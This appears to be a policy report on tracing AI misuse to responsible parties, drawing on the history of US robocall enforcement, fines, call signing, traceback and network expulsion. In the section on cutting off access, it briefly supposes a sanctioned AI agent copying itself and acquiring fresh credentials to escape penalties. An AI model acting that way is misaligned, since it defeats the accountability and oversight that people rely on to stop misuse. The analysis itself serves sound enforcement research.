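# Tracing AI misuse to a responsible party: what the enforcement of robocall rules shows

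## Why a rule against misuse needs a way to find the offender

Attribution means establishing which person or organisation is responsible for an act or an output. It matters in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) because many rules are conduct rules, which forbid an act rather than a way of building a system. Such rules forbid, for example, cloning a voice to cheat a family out of money or to deceive voters. To enforce a conduct rule, a government ordinarily has to find out who broke it, or at least find a company able to cut that person off, though how strictly this holds is disputed. The United States has long faced this problem with robocalls, automated phone calls that Congress restricted in 1991. Three decades later, Americans were still receiving more than 50 billion unlawful ones a year, according to the R Street Institute's *The government can't stop those AI robocalls,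 so stay skeptical*.

A similar case happened in California in May 2026. A man phoned Deborah Del Mastro from a local number with no name attached and said he had her daughter. Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising, but her daughter was at work all day. For the next five and a half hours, the caller stayed on the line and threatened the family while Del Mastro and her husband drove between shops, sending a total of $5,400 to Mexico that a recipient could pick up in cash within minutes. Del Mastro (2026) described the call in *The Worst Day of My Life*, for the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a hearing on fraud against older people.

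*Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) reported that the scammers had used AI to mimic the daughter and that the local police were investigating. Del Mastro did not expect to get the money back. Extortion by telephone was a crime long before anyone could clone a voice, and the lawyer Matthew Ferraro told the same hearing that "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI" (*Prepared Testimony*, 2026). So the law already covered the act, but the police had not publicly named a suspect when Quigley wrote. Such cases are now common enough for the FBI to count them separately. Moneywise, a personal-finance site, reports that the bureau received 22,364 complaints with some link to AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million.

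### Attribution, traceability and provenance

A system is traceable if it leaves records that let someone work out afterwards who was responsible for an action. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare traceability to licence plates. A bystander cannot identify a driver from the plate, but the police can look it up in a registry. The paper also suggests tagging internet calls made by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) with the identity of the person controlling it. That identity need not be public, because a trusted party could hold it and release it only for legal action.

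Provenance is information on where a piece of content came from and how someone made it, but it may not identify who is responsible for a harmful use, a gap that Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*. Signed metadata on an image, for example, may show only whether a particular tool produced it. Software that merely detects AI content gives an investigator even less, since it doesn't identify the maker, date or purpose. The maker may also be the wrong person to look for, because the person who generated an image need not be the one who posted it. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a harmless AI picture of a street becomes a threat when somebody posts it with the caption "I know your address".

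A gatekeeper is a company that can refuse an offender a service the offender needs. Examples include phone companies, web hosts, payment firms, app stores, and AI providers (companies that develop AI models or offer them as a service). The legal use of the word owes much to Reinier Kraakman, whose *Gatekeepers* (1986) used "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

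### From an output to a defendant

Fining the person behind a cloned voice requires investigators to connect the output to the tool that made it, the tool to a customer account, the account to a real person, and that person to a court with power over them or to assets a court can seize.

The first depends on evidence in the output. Del Mastro heard a voice on a phone line, so unless somebody recorded it, there is no file to examine. Even a recording helps only if it contains a mark or pattern that points to one company's software.

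The second depends on that company's records. An AI provider may keep logs that match outputs to accounts, but Guan and colleagues point out that the provider may operate in another jurisdiction and decline to cooperate, or that the user may have run an open tool on a home computer. A person using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may have no customer account to trace.

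Tracing an action to an account does not always identify a person. Chan and colleagues note that some services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user. Banks do better because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to establish and record who a customer is before serving them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that attempts something similar for AI agents by tying each one to a verified person. One government agency holds the person's identity and another holds the link between agent and pseudonym, so neither can name the person alone, and a legal authority has to compel both. He and colleagues concede that the verified person may still be a "straw principal", a real legal person, properly on record, who is not the party actually responsible.

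Detective work does the least to repair the last connection. Police may know who an offender is but have no court that can summon them and no bank account to freeze. Ferraro told the senators that overseas fraud rings often run romance scams at industrial scale.

AI agents can add steps to the early part of the trail from an act to the person responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines a swarm in which one model starts 17 copies of itself, consults a second company's model and delegates work to a third. Anyone tracing an act would have to follow it back through all of them to reach a human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the agent's legal status, because an agent has no registered identity through which a penalty could reach the person behind it.

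A fine fails if the trail from the act to the offender breaks at any point, but a single act usually leaves more than one trail. If Quigley's report is right, the voice Del Mastro heard passed through an AI tool. The call passed through phone companies, and the money through transfer firms. She had two phone numbers, several receipts and a payee's name, which might belong to the caller, a hired collector or someone whose identity the caller had used. An investigator needs only one trail that leads all the way to the offender.

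### What a fine is worth to the offender

The economics of crime gives a way to estimate how much those breaks weaken deterrence. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In his model, the main ways to deter them are to raise the probability of conviction, *p*, or the size of the punishment, *f*. The number of offences is a function *O(p, f, u)*, where *u* stands for everything else, such as income from honest work, and offences fall when either *p* or *f* rises. Stigler (1974) gives the simplest version in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, where the expected punishment is approximately the probability of conviction times the punishment. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is then an expected punishment of $100.

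Becker's *p* is a single number, but it covers several events. For a fine against an anonymous caller it helps to write them out, and to add the step of actually getting the money:

expected penalty = chance of identification × chance of prosecution × chance of collection × fine

Each chance assumes success at the step before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators identify one offender in a thousand, that prosecutors win a case against half of those, and that the state collects one fine in ten. With a fine of $6 million,

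0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $6,000,000 = $300.

Del Mastro's caller took eighteen times that in an afternoon.

A tenfold rise in any one factor would raise the penalty tenfold, but identification has the most room to rise. Winning a case against every identified offender would raise the penalty from $300 to $600, collecting every fine would raise it to $3,000, and identifying every offender would raise it to $300,000. The order would change with other starting numbers. For example, if the police knew most offenders by name but all of them lived abroad, collection would have the most room to rise.

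Legislators can also raise the fine, which costs less than hiring investigators. Becker described a continuous political pressure to keep police spending low and compensate by harshly punishing the few people the courts convict. But a higher fine stops helping once it exceeds what the state can collect from the offender. If the state can collect only $600,000, it gets the same amount from a $60 million fine as from a $6 million one. With a 1 in 2,000 chance that the offender has to pay, the expected penalty is $300 in both cases.

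There is some evidence that the probability of conviction deters crime more than the severity of punishment does. Becker cited early studies of seven American felonies in which this was usually true, and showed that it implies offenders like risk. The felonies included crimes like burglary and robbery, so the result may not apply to phone fraud.

Making more calls does not necessarily make a caller easier to identify. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of identifying the caller, the same formula gives about a 63% chance after a thousand calls. But the formula assumes that each call's chance is independent of the others. If the caller is hard to find because a phone company keeps no records, the missing records make the thousandth call as hard to trace as the first.

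Identification also has to be correct. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the difference between the punishment the guilty and the innocent can expect. A system that regularly named straw principals instead of the real offenders would have this defect, even if it supplied many names.

### Three ways to enforce

Punishing the offender requires the most attribution, because the government must identify the offender by name and then have a court or assets within reach. A government has two other options.

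An enforcer can cut off an offender's access by having a company close the account, block the number or take down the site. This doesn't require the offender's name, only enough knowledge of the path an act took to find the account or company it came through. But offenders come back. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and acquire fresh credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" wind up one firm and start another to escape the first firm's liabilities. A human fraudster can do something similar with a new e-mail address and a prepaid card.

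A regulator can instead hold a gatekeeper liable for what its customers do. Courts have long done this in other fields. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman, 2004) mentions bars that are sometimes liable when a patron drives off drunk and hurts someone, and car owners who are liable for an accident caused by a person they lent the car to. To use this method, a regulator must be able to trace the act to the gatekeeper and identify it, which is usually far easier than identifying the offender. The gatekeeper also has to be within the regulator's reach. If the gatekeeper is subject to a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, its files may also contain the offender's name. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* describes regulators using internet intermediaries both to remove access to material and to identify wrongdoers.

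### Four views of what enforcement needs

One view is that attribution must come first. He and colleagues argue that when an AI agent's action has legal consequences, only a reliable way to trace it to a specific legal person carries legal force, because one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". *How to Count AIs* similarly argues that nobody can begin to assess whether a human was negligent before linking the AI that acted to the human who sent it.

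Another argument is that the state can stop misconduct without learning who was behind it, if offenders can reach victims only through gatekeepers, companies that can refuse them service, and those companies are penalized for serving them. This builds on Kraakman's point that gatekeepers can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

Other people think the real limit on enforcement is money and political will. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) put reported scam losses in 2025 at $20.87 billion and partly blamed an executive branch unwilling to hold technology companies accountable. The committee's chairman, Senator Rick Scott (2026), said a scam report is useful only if law enforcement can act on it, and backed a bill to fund specialised police training.

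The remaining view is that tracing everyone does more harm than good, since it means keeping records on every lawful user to catch a few offenders. The legal scholar Seth Kreimer described how governments that cannot easily punish online speakers enlist private companies as "proxy censors". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2012) argued that liability and the cost of monitoring discourage intermediaries from letting users post at all.

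## Robocalls from 1991 to 2019: bans and fines without caller identity

For nearly three decades, the United States fought robocalls mainly by banning them and fining the callers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, shared this work with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. By 2010 the agencies had broad rules on callers' conduct, but nobody had a reliable way to know who was calling.

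### What the three laws banned

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans the use of an artificial or recorded voice in calls to home phones, unless the person called has consented, there is an emergency or another exemption applies. Calls to mobile phones also need consent if the caller uses a recorded voice or an autodialler, equipment that generates or stores numbers and dials them. According to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a yearly report to Congress, a recorded message must also begin by identifying the caller. The early law had no stronger requirement on caller identity, and this one relied on callers to name themselves, so a fraudster could break it by giving a false company name and be no easier to find.

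The FTC created the national Do Not Call Registry in 2003. Telemarketers generally may not call numbers that people have added to it. In testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's 2018 hearing *Abusive Robocalls and How We Can Stop Them*, the FTC counted more than 229 million active numbers and called the Registry "tremendously successful" at stopping unwanted calls from legitimate telemarketers. More than 17,000 telemarketers had consulted it in the previous fiscal year, but it had no effect on callers who never checked it. In September 2009, the FTC banned most recorded sales calls, even to numbers that weren't on the Registry.

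The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which became law in December 2010, prohibits falsifying the number or name shown on the screen when a phone rings, known as spoofing, if the caller does it "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Congress included the test of intent because some spoofing is useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the examples of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but displays the office number, and a domestic violence shelter that hides its number. The act didn't make harmful spoofing any harder to do, and until Congress amended it in 2018, it didn't let the FCC act against spoofed calls from abroad.

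Procedural rules also weakened the bans. Before fining someone for illegal robocalls, the FCC generally had to send them a warning and then catch them breaking the rules again. It had one year to act on a robocall violation and two years to act on spoofing, and finding the caller could take most of that time. At the end of 2019, Congress removed the warning requirement and extended both periods to four years, though for robocalls only where the violation was intentional.

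### How calls became cheap and hard to trace

Telemarketing used to require specialised hardware and a large staff, so a big operation was expensive and fairly conspicuous. By 2012, experts were telling the FTC that a robocaller needed only a computer with an internet connection.

Adrian Abramovich, a telemarketer the FCC was trying to fine, described the new business to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said anyone could download free dialling software, adapt it and run it on a rented cloud server. The caller then opened an account with a small internet-calling company. Several of these companies advertised "short duration" service, a trade term for robocalls. Abramovich estimated that one person with some technical support could make 10,000 calls a day. The software let the user choose any caller ID, and the phone companies "never ask". Some companies mixed robocalls with ordinary conversations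 before passing both on to larger networks, which made the traffic look normal. Abramovich thought such a company could easily earn $1 million or $2 million a year this way.

These small companies also made the calls harder to trace. Many phone companies have no direct connection to each other, so a call may cross several networks. An investigator who can't trust the caller ID has to follow the call back through each network. The FTC told the senators that these traces failed "all too often" because one company on the route had kept no records.

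Billing practices helped robocallers too. Most people hang up on a recording within seconds, and wholesale phone companies commonly bill in six-second steps instead of whole minutes. At one cent a minute, a six-second call costs a tenth of a cent:

$0.01 × 6/60 = $0.001 per call, or $1,000 for a million calls.

If the company rounded every call up to a minute, the same million calls would cost $10,000. The FTC put the going rate at a fraction of a cent per minute, so the $1,000 estimate is probably too high. If one person in 100,000 falls for the pitch and loses $400, the caller takes $4,000 from a million calls, which more than covers the estimated $1,000 cost even though the other 999,990 people pay nothing.

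The bans did not stop robocalls from increasing at these prices. Robocall complaints to the FTC rose from about 63,000 a month at the end of 2009 to nearly 400,000 a month in the 2017 fiscal year, although a technical fault inflated the count for two months of that year.

### Fines levied and fines collected

According to FCC records that *The Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2019 through a freedom of information request, the FCC had ordered violators of the robocall and telemarketing rules to pay $208.4 million since 2015. The government had collected $6,790 of that, or about a third of a cent for every $100.

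That ratio largely reflects two cases. The FCC had proposed fines of $120 million against Abramovich and $82.1 million against Philip Roesel, who sold insurance, and it issued both final orders in 2018. The two fines made up about 97% of the total, and neither order was a year old when the *Journal* published its figures. Even without them, $6,790 is only about 0.1% of the remaining $6 million or so.

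The FTC did better, collecting $121 million out of $1.5 billion, or about 8%. Its figures go back to 2004, cover all Do Not Call cases, and include money meant for victims as well as penalties. By April 2018, the FTC's concluded robocall cases had brought in a little over $29 million.

One reason for the gap is that the FTC's total comes from court judgments, while the FCC issues a forfeiture, a civil fine, by its own order and has to ask the Justice Department to sue if the offender doesn't pay. The FTC also had some richer targets. In 2017 a court ordered the satellite television company Dish Network, which was too large to vanish easily, to pay $280 million over tens of millions of calls, with part of the money going to four states. Smaller defendants often settled for a large penalty but paid little of it. Justin Ramsey, whose operation pitched home security systems by robocall, agreed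 to a $2.2 million penalty that the FTC suspended once he paid $65,000. Caribbean Cruise Line's penalty was $7.73 million, according to Consumer Reports (2019), with part of it suspended after a payment of $500,000. The FTC's recoveries later grew to about $290 million across 147 resolved cases, according to the FTC's *Enforcement of the Do Not Call Registry*.

The FCC's record hardly improved. The FCC reported that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any money in 2024 for violations of the robocall and spoofing laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department actively pursued two of nine unpaid cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. The department often could not find the offenders or gave other cases priority.

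Scott Rhodes was one of the few people the Department of Justice did pursue. The department sued to recover a $9.9 million forfeiture for 4,959 spoofed calls, and a court entered judgment for that amount in March 2024, three years after the FCC referred the case. The judgment probably produced no cash that year, since the FCC reported no collections, although the Congressional Research Service says the department "recovered" the money.

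The FTC told the senators that its recent cases had stopped billions of calls, because courts shut down the operations and banned many of the people running them from telemarketing. But some offenders soon returned. The FTC alleged that several defendants in one debt-relief scheme had worked for a nearly identical business that a court had closed in 2016, and had set up the new one within weeks. It also sued a home security company, Alliance Security, for making more than a million illegal calls while under a 2014 order for earlier ones.

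### The case of Adrian Abramovich

Abramovich's calls offered holiday deals supposedly from companies such as Marriott, Expedia and TripAdvisor. Anyone who pressed 1 reached a call centre selling packages for Mexican resorts. The FCC had been looking for the source of the calls since December 2015, when a medical paging service complained that robocalls were disrupting it.

TripAdvisor was also looking for the source of the calls, because customers had complained about the use of its name. According to AARP, after months of work the company's head of anti-fraud, Fred Garvin, happened to receive one of the calls, and the company worked backwards from that call. Skift (2017) credited TripAdvisor's investigators with a key role in finding Abramovich.

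The FCC then demanded three months of records from Abramovich's phone company. According to the National Law Review, the records listed 96,758,223 calls between October and December 2016, with the number called, caller ID, time, duration and caller's internet address for each. FCC staff found that, in a sample of these calls, the first six digits of each caller ID matched those of the number called. This practice, known as neighbour spoofing, makes a call look local. Manatt's *FCC’s Record $120M Spoofing Forfeiture Final* reports that the FCC accused Abramovich's companies of doing this to trick people into answering.

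In June 2017 the FCC proposed the $120 million fine for spoofing alone. The National Law Review's *FCC Acts on Serial Spoofing* explains that the FCC could fine a spoofer without a prior warning, but had to start with a citation for the robocalls themselves. Under the 1991 act, which Congress had written to stop such calls, the FCC therefore only gave Abramovich a warning for nearly 97 million recorded calls.

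Abramovich appeared before the Senate under subpoena in April 2018 and denied any intent to defraud. He said the resorts were real and that fewer than 2% of the people called had any meaningful interaction with the calls. The chairman, Senator John Thune, replied that this was nearly two million people in three months. Abramovich had also asked the FCC for a fine he could afford. The FCC made the full amount final the next month and referred the unpaid debt to the Justice Department in August. Kelley Drye's *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*, a law firm's analysis from 2019, found that the government had still collected none of the fine. The department had until May 2023, five years after the order, to sue. The FCC's December 2025 report lists the case among its referrals for non-payment and mentions no recovery.

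The government identified Abramovich and had his call records, but it failed to collect the fine. According to *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, Abramovich did not dispute that he was responsible for the calls, only that he had meant to defraud anyone. The fine came to about $1.24 per call, more than a thousand times what a six-second call would have cost at one cent a minute. That would have been a strong deterrent if he had expected to pay it, but with almost no chance of collection, the expected penalty was close to zero.

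The case is weaker evidence that attribution was working in general. The FCC needed luck, a phone company that had kept its records, and a caller within reach of an American subpoena. It also needed time, and Abramovich made those 97 million calls at least nine months after the complaint that started the investigation. *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel* supported the fine but compared pursuing a single offender to "emptying the ocean with a teaspoon". Americans had received 3.4 billion robocalls the month before. At his 2016 pace of about 32 million a month, Abramovich would have made roughly 1% of them.

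### *FCC v. AT&T* and the value of a fine

In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court explained how little an FCC fine requires of the person fined. The case concerned customer privacy, not robocalls. In 2024 the FCC had fined the largest mobile phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. The companies paid, then argued in court that the fines violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings.

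The Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one because the agency's forfeiture orders are not binding. Unlike the securities regulator, which could garnish wages to collect its penalties, the FCC has no power to collect anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a recipient who ignores an order owes no interest and faces no penalty for not paying. The FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the recipient in its other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. The order's only legal effect is to allow the Justice Department to sue. If it does, it has to prove the whole case again, before a jury if the defendant wants one, and the FCC's findings carry no weight.

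This makes ignoring the fine the obvious choice for a robocaller. Someone who waits five years for a lawsuit owes no more than on the first day and could use the money in the meantime. From 2018 to 2023, a lawsuit followed in about two cases out of nine. Robocallers were ignoring their fines well before the Court ruled, so the decision probably changed little for them.

It may matter more for phone companies. Kelley Drye observed that companies with FCC licences usually settle, because they need a good relationship with their regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* argues that the FCC keeps considerable leverage over these companies, since it can still put them through long investigations and publish findings against them. The Congressional Research Service expects that some will now be more willing to refuse payment and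 wait for a trial. Even so, an FCC fine is a more credible threat to a company with a licence and a reputation than to an individual making robocalls from a rented server.

Congress could let the FCC go to court itself. The FCC Legal Enforcement Act, a Senate bill that did not become law, would have allowed this whenever the Justice Department failed to sue within a set period. Even with that power, the FCC could not collect fines from the many robocallers who don't have the money. Kelley Drye thought the FCC very likely knew that it could not collect some of its largest fines, and may have imposed them to send a message or to drive the offenders out of business.

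Abramovich suggested that the senators instead go after the "five or six companies" that openly sold phone service to robocallers. He had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but those companies were easier to find than their customers because they advertised on the web, and they depended on larger networks continuing to accept their calls.

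## Robocalls since 2019: signed calls, traceback and expulsion from the network

Congress soon turned its attention to phone companies like the ones Abramovich had described. The TRACED Act, which became law at the end of 2019, gave the FCC more time to fine callers and led to new duties for the companies that carry calls. A phone company now has to sign its customers' calls and answer quickly when investigators ask where a call came from. It also needs an entry in a public register, and if the FCC removes the entry, other companies are no longer allowed to accept its calls. The FCC can expel a phone company this way without identifying any callers.

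### How a phone company signs a call

Under STIR/SHAKEN, phone companies cryptographically sign calls to vouch for their caller ID. When a customer dials, their phone company creates a short record containing the caller ID number, the number dialled, the time and a grade called the attestation level. The company signs this record with a private key and sends it with the call. The company that delivers the call looks up the signer's certificate and uses it to check the signature. If someone has changed the caller ID on the way, the check fails.

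The attestation level shows how much the signer claims to know. At level A, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number displayed. At level B, it vouches only that it knows the customer. At level C, it vouches for neither and records only that the call entered its network from elsewhere, such as from a foreign phone company.

If a dentist's office calls a patient from a number that its phone company assigned to it, the company can sign the call with an A. If a call centre phones patients for the dentist and displays the dentist's number, the call centre's phone company may know its customer but have no proof that the dentist agreed. In that case it should sign with a B. An American phone company that accepts a call from a foreign network would normally sign it with a C.

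Even an A-level attestation does not make a call legal. A telemarketer who sends illegal recordings from its own number is entitled to one. A fraudster who rents a number under an invented company name will also get one if the phone company believes the name. An investigator learns from the signature which phone company vouched for the call. *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, published by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, points out that this was always the purpose. Under the technical standard, the signature should identify whoever brought the call onto the network in a way that party can't later deny, and each signer should build a good or bad reputation over time.

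Many calls still travel without a usable signature. The FCC's June 2021 deadline applied only to networks that carry calls by internet technology, and some companies got extensions because of hardship or older equipment. A call generally loses its signature when it crosses an older network. TransNexus reports that the company where the call started had signed 65% of the suspect calls that investigators traced in 2025. The other 35% were signed by another company or not at all. These figures cover only suspect calls, so they don't measure the share of ordinary calls that are unsigned.

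### How a traceback finds the source

A traceback follows a call backwards, one phone company at a time, to the company that let it onto the network. The Industry Traceback Group has run these traces under an FCC designation since July 2020.

If a woman in Ohio gets a fraudulent call that passed through four phone companies, the Group starts with her own company and gives it the time of the call and both phone numbers. Her company checks its records and names the company that handed it the call. The Group then asks that company the same question, and so on, until it reaches one whose own customer placed the call. Each company has 24 hours to answer, so a trace through four companies should take no more than four days. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026) says the Group also collects signing data at every step, which helps it identify the source sooner. Rupy is a telecommunications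 lawyer who helped develop the Group and now represents clients fighting robocalls.

Missing records used to end many traces, but a company that ignores traceback requests now risks losing its access to the network. The FCC blocked eight companies in November 2026 for ignoring several requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). All other companies on American networks had two days from 13 November to stop taking calls from the eight. The FCC only had to show that the eight had failed to answer, not that any of them had knowingly helped a fraudster.

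A traceback can stop a caller without government involvement because it alerts the caller's phone company to the problem. According to Traceback Group figures that Rupy cites, 95% of completed tracebacks in 2022 led to some action, and nearly 70% ended with the phone company warning the caller or closing the account. These figures are self-reported, exclude traces the Group couldn't complete, and don't show how many callers later opened an account with another phone company. Federal and state enforcers can look up the results in the Group's online portal and use them to send warning letters or bring lawsuits.

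### How the FCC expels a phone company

The register is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC opened in April 2021. It first covered only the companies at the two ends of a call, but the FCC later added those in the middle and the gateway companies that bring in calls from abroad. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), every phone company must file details of its business, a statement on whether it signs calls, and a plan for keeping illegal robocalls off its network. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026.

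A phone company may accept calls directly from another company only if the other company is listed in the Database, so removal cuts a company off from the rest of the American network. Removal also works much faster than a fine, because the FCC doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit or a payment. The other phone companies carry out the order, and they could lose their own place in the network if they didn't. American companies must also refuse calls from foreign companies that aren't listed, which gives the FCC some power even over a foreign company that would ignore its fines.

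Unlike a fine, expulsion also harms a phone company's lawful customers. A small company may have a few robocallers among hundreds of lawful customers, and all of them lose service when other networks stop accepting the company's calls.

The FCC has used this power on a large scale. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies from the Database, then more than 1,200 later that month. Cord Cutters News' *The FCC Will Discuss Further Crackdowns on Robocallers in December* describes the larger group as "non-compliant". A year later, the Database held about ten times as many filings as the 1,200 removed. But the number of removals doesn't show how many illegal calls the companies had carried, and some may have carried none.

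Getting into the Database has been easy, considering how severe a penalty removal is. Companies supply their own details, and some have used the stolen identities of other businesses in their filings. The FCC worries about offenders who register again after being removed.

### The auto-warranty calls

In 2021, a group of companies including Sumco Panama made more than 5 billion robocalls in three months, offering extended car warranties. The companies made about as many calls every two days as Abramovich had made in three months.

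In July 2022, the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to phone companies carrying the calls, then ordered every US phone company to take steps against the calls. Rupy, citing the FCC's later order against the group, reports that the calls fell 80% within 24 hours. Further action by the FCC and state attorneys general "virtually eliminated" the campaign.

The FCC then fined the group nearly $300 million in August 2023. This was the largest sum in the case, but the calls had mostly stopped a year earlier. The fine came to about six cents for each of the 5 billion calls, compared with $1.24 for each of Abramovich's.

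There is no sign that anyone has paid the fine. The FCC referred it to the Justice Department on 21 September 2023, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). The Congressional Research Service found that the government collected none of the 2023 robocall penalties that year, and the FCC reported no collections in 2024. The FCC's report, from December 2025, still lists the group among offenders referred for non-payment. If the five-year limit in Abramovich's case applies here, the department has until August 2028 to sue.

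The blocking worked, but as far as anyone can tell, the fine had no effect. To stop the calls, the FCC had to know how to recognise them and which phone companies were carrying them, but it did not need to find the group's money or get any of its members into court.

The order still came more than a year after those 5 billion calls, a long time for a method whose main advantage is speed. The 80% fall applies only to calls about car warranties. The same callers could have switched to a different sales pitch, and a one-day count of warranty calls would not show it.

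Rupy also gives two examples of calls falling before the new system existed. Robocalls about holidays and timeshares dropped by 50% in 2017 after the FCC acted against that business (he cites the order against Abramovich). Unlawful health insurance robocalls fell by 60% in 2019 after the FTC took action. This suggests that catching a very large caller can reduce one type of call for a while, even if the government never collects the fine. But Americans still received 3.4 billion robocalls in April 2018, so other callers were keeping the total high.

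### How far robocalls have fallen

The phone industry, whose own performance is in question, claims that scam robocalls have fallen by about 80% from their peak. That figure leaves out many other unwanted calls, such as recorded sales calls for real products, which can be illegal even when they aren't scams.

YouMail, a company that sells robocall protection, estimates that Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls of all kinds in April 2026, or about 13 per person. The Congressional Research Service uses YouMail's data. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives almost the same figure for June. Both figures are about a quarter higher than the 3.4 billion of April 2018.

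The two claims can both be true, because YouMail's total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders and school closures. If scam calls have fallen by 80%, other robocalls have more than made up for the drop. At the April rate, Americans get about 50 billion robocalls a year, including lawful ones, so the R Street Institute's figure of more than 50 billion unlawful calls is probably too high.

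Complaints to the FCC provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the industry or YouMail. In the FCC report, complaints about deceptive caller ID, the problem that signing calls was meant to solve, fell 49%, from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry fell less over the same period, from 97,677 to 73,028, and rose 26% in 2024. The fall in spoofing complaints suggests that signatures helped but doesn't prove it. People may have become less likely to complain or less able to tell that a number was false, and the FCC can count one complaint under several headings.

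*Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that a 50-state coalition is pressing the FCC for stronger rules. The article says Americans received 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them. Because that total combines calls and texts, it can't be used to test the industry's claim about calls. It does suggest a gap in the system, since STIR/SHAKEN and the Database cover only voice calls. The Congressional Research Service found that texts were the most common way for impostors to reach their victims in 2025.

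### Where the callers went

In 2020, about half of the Traceback Group's tracebacks of suspect calls ended with a foreign origin. In 2025, fewer than 10% did, according to TransNexus.

The fall from 50% to under 10% does not show that foreign robocallers have mostly given up, because the Group determines the country of origin from what phone companies report about themselves, including in their Database filings. A caller in another country who opens an account with an American phone company can therefore appear as a domestic source. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of illegal robocalls, and perhaps most of them, still come from overseas. The fall is better evidence that callers changed how they enter the network than that fewer of them operate from abroad.

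The phone companies also keep changing. Tracebacks in 2025 identified 30 or more new companies in an average month, and most were based in the United States, according to their filings. Appearing in a traceback doesn't prove that a company did anything wrong, because it may only have passed the call along. But the turnover makes it harder to build the reputations that STIR/SHAKEN depends on. A two-month-old company has no record to judge it by, and if the FCC removes it, its owners can start another.

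Some callers also got signatures they should not have had. About 75 tracebacks involved a spoofed number signed with an A, the level that is supposed to rule out spoofing. In about 45 tracebacks, a spoofed call with an A came from a hacked calling platform. If those 45 are among the 75, most of the false A signatures came from break-ins, not from phone companies willing to lie.

A larger group of about 1,000 tracebacks had an A or B from a company further along the route. Both levels require the signer to know the customer, but a company in the middle of a route usually knows only the phone company that handed it the call. In some cases, the company that signed the call was not on the call's route. A few companies signed calls with certificates that were no longer valid.

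Other callers avoid the signing system. Rupy describes fraudsters hacking the internal phone systems of ordinary businesses and calling from them, so the calls seem to come from a real company with a normal history. A traceback would lead to that company, which is another victim, and could continue to the offender only if the company had kept records of the break-in.

Fraudsters also use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls through them. Because the calls start inside a mobile company's network, they look like calls from ordinary mobile phones and bypass the STIR/SHAKEN checks. SIM boxes also spread the calls over many numbers, so software that looks for one number making thousands of calls may miss them.

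These methods are a sign that the controls have had some effect. The Traceback Group believes that SIM boxes cost more than the older methods, and callers would have little reason to pay more if the older methods still got their calls through. The extra cost matters because robocalls are profitable only when they are cheap. In the earlier example, a million calls cost $1,000 and brought in $4,000. If the cost rose to a hypothetical $5,000, the same scam would lose $1,000.

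But a caller can respond by making more money from each victim. Rupy sees a shift from mass calling towards targeted schemes with live callers and emotional appeals, and the FTC has warned that scammers clone the voices of relatives and bosses. The man who called Deborah Del Mastro made $5,400 from a single victim, so he could have paid thousands of times the usual price for his calls and still made a profit. Controls that make mass calling expensive therefore do little to stop scammers who need to make only a few calls.

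The move to SIM boxes helps the police in one way: the boxes generally have to be in the United States, so there may be equipment to seize and someone to arrest, even if the organisers are abroad. Rupy cites a report by USTelecom, the phone companies' trade association, that illegal calls from SIM boxes declined after the Traceback Group and the large mobile companies set up a task force against them.

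### What the FCC proposed in 2026

The FCC made three main proposals in 2026 to close gaps that let illegal calls through. One covers the customers who make calls, another covers the phone companies that pass calls to each other, and the third covers entry to the Database.

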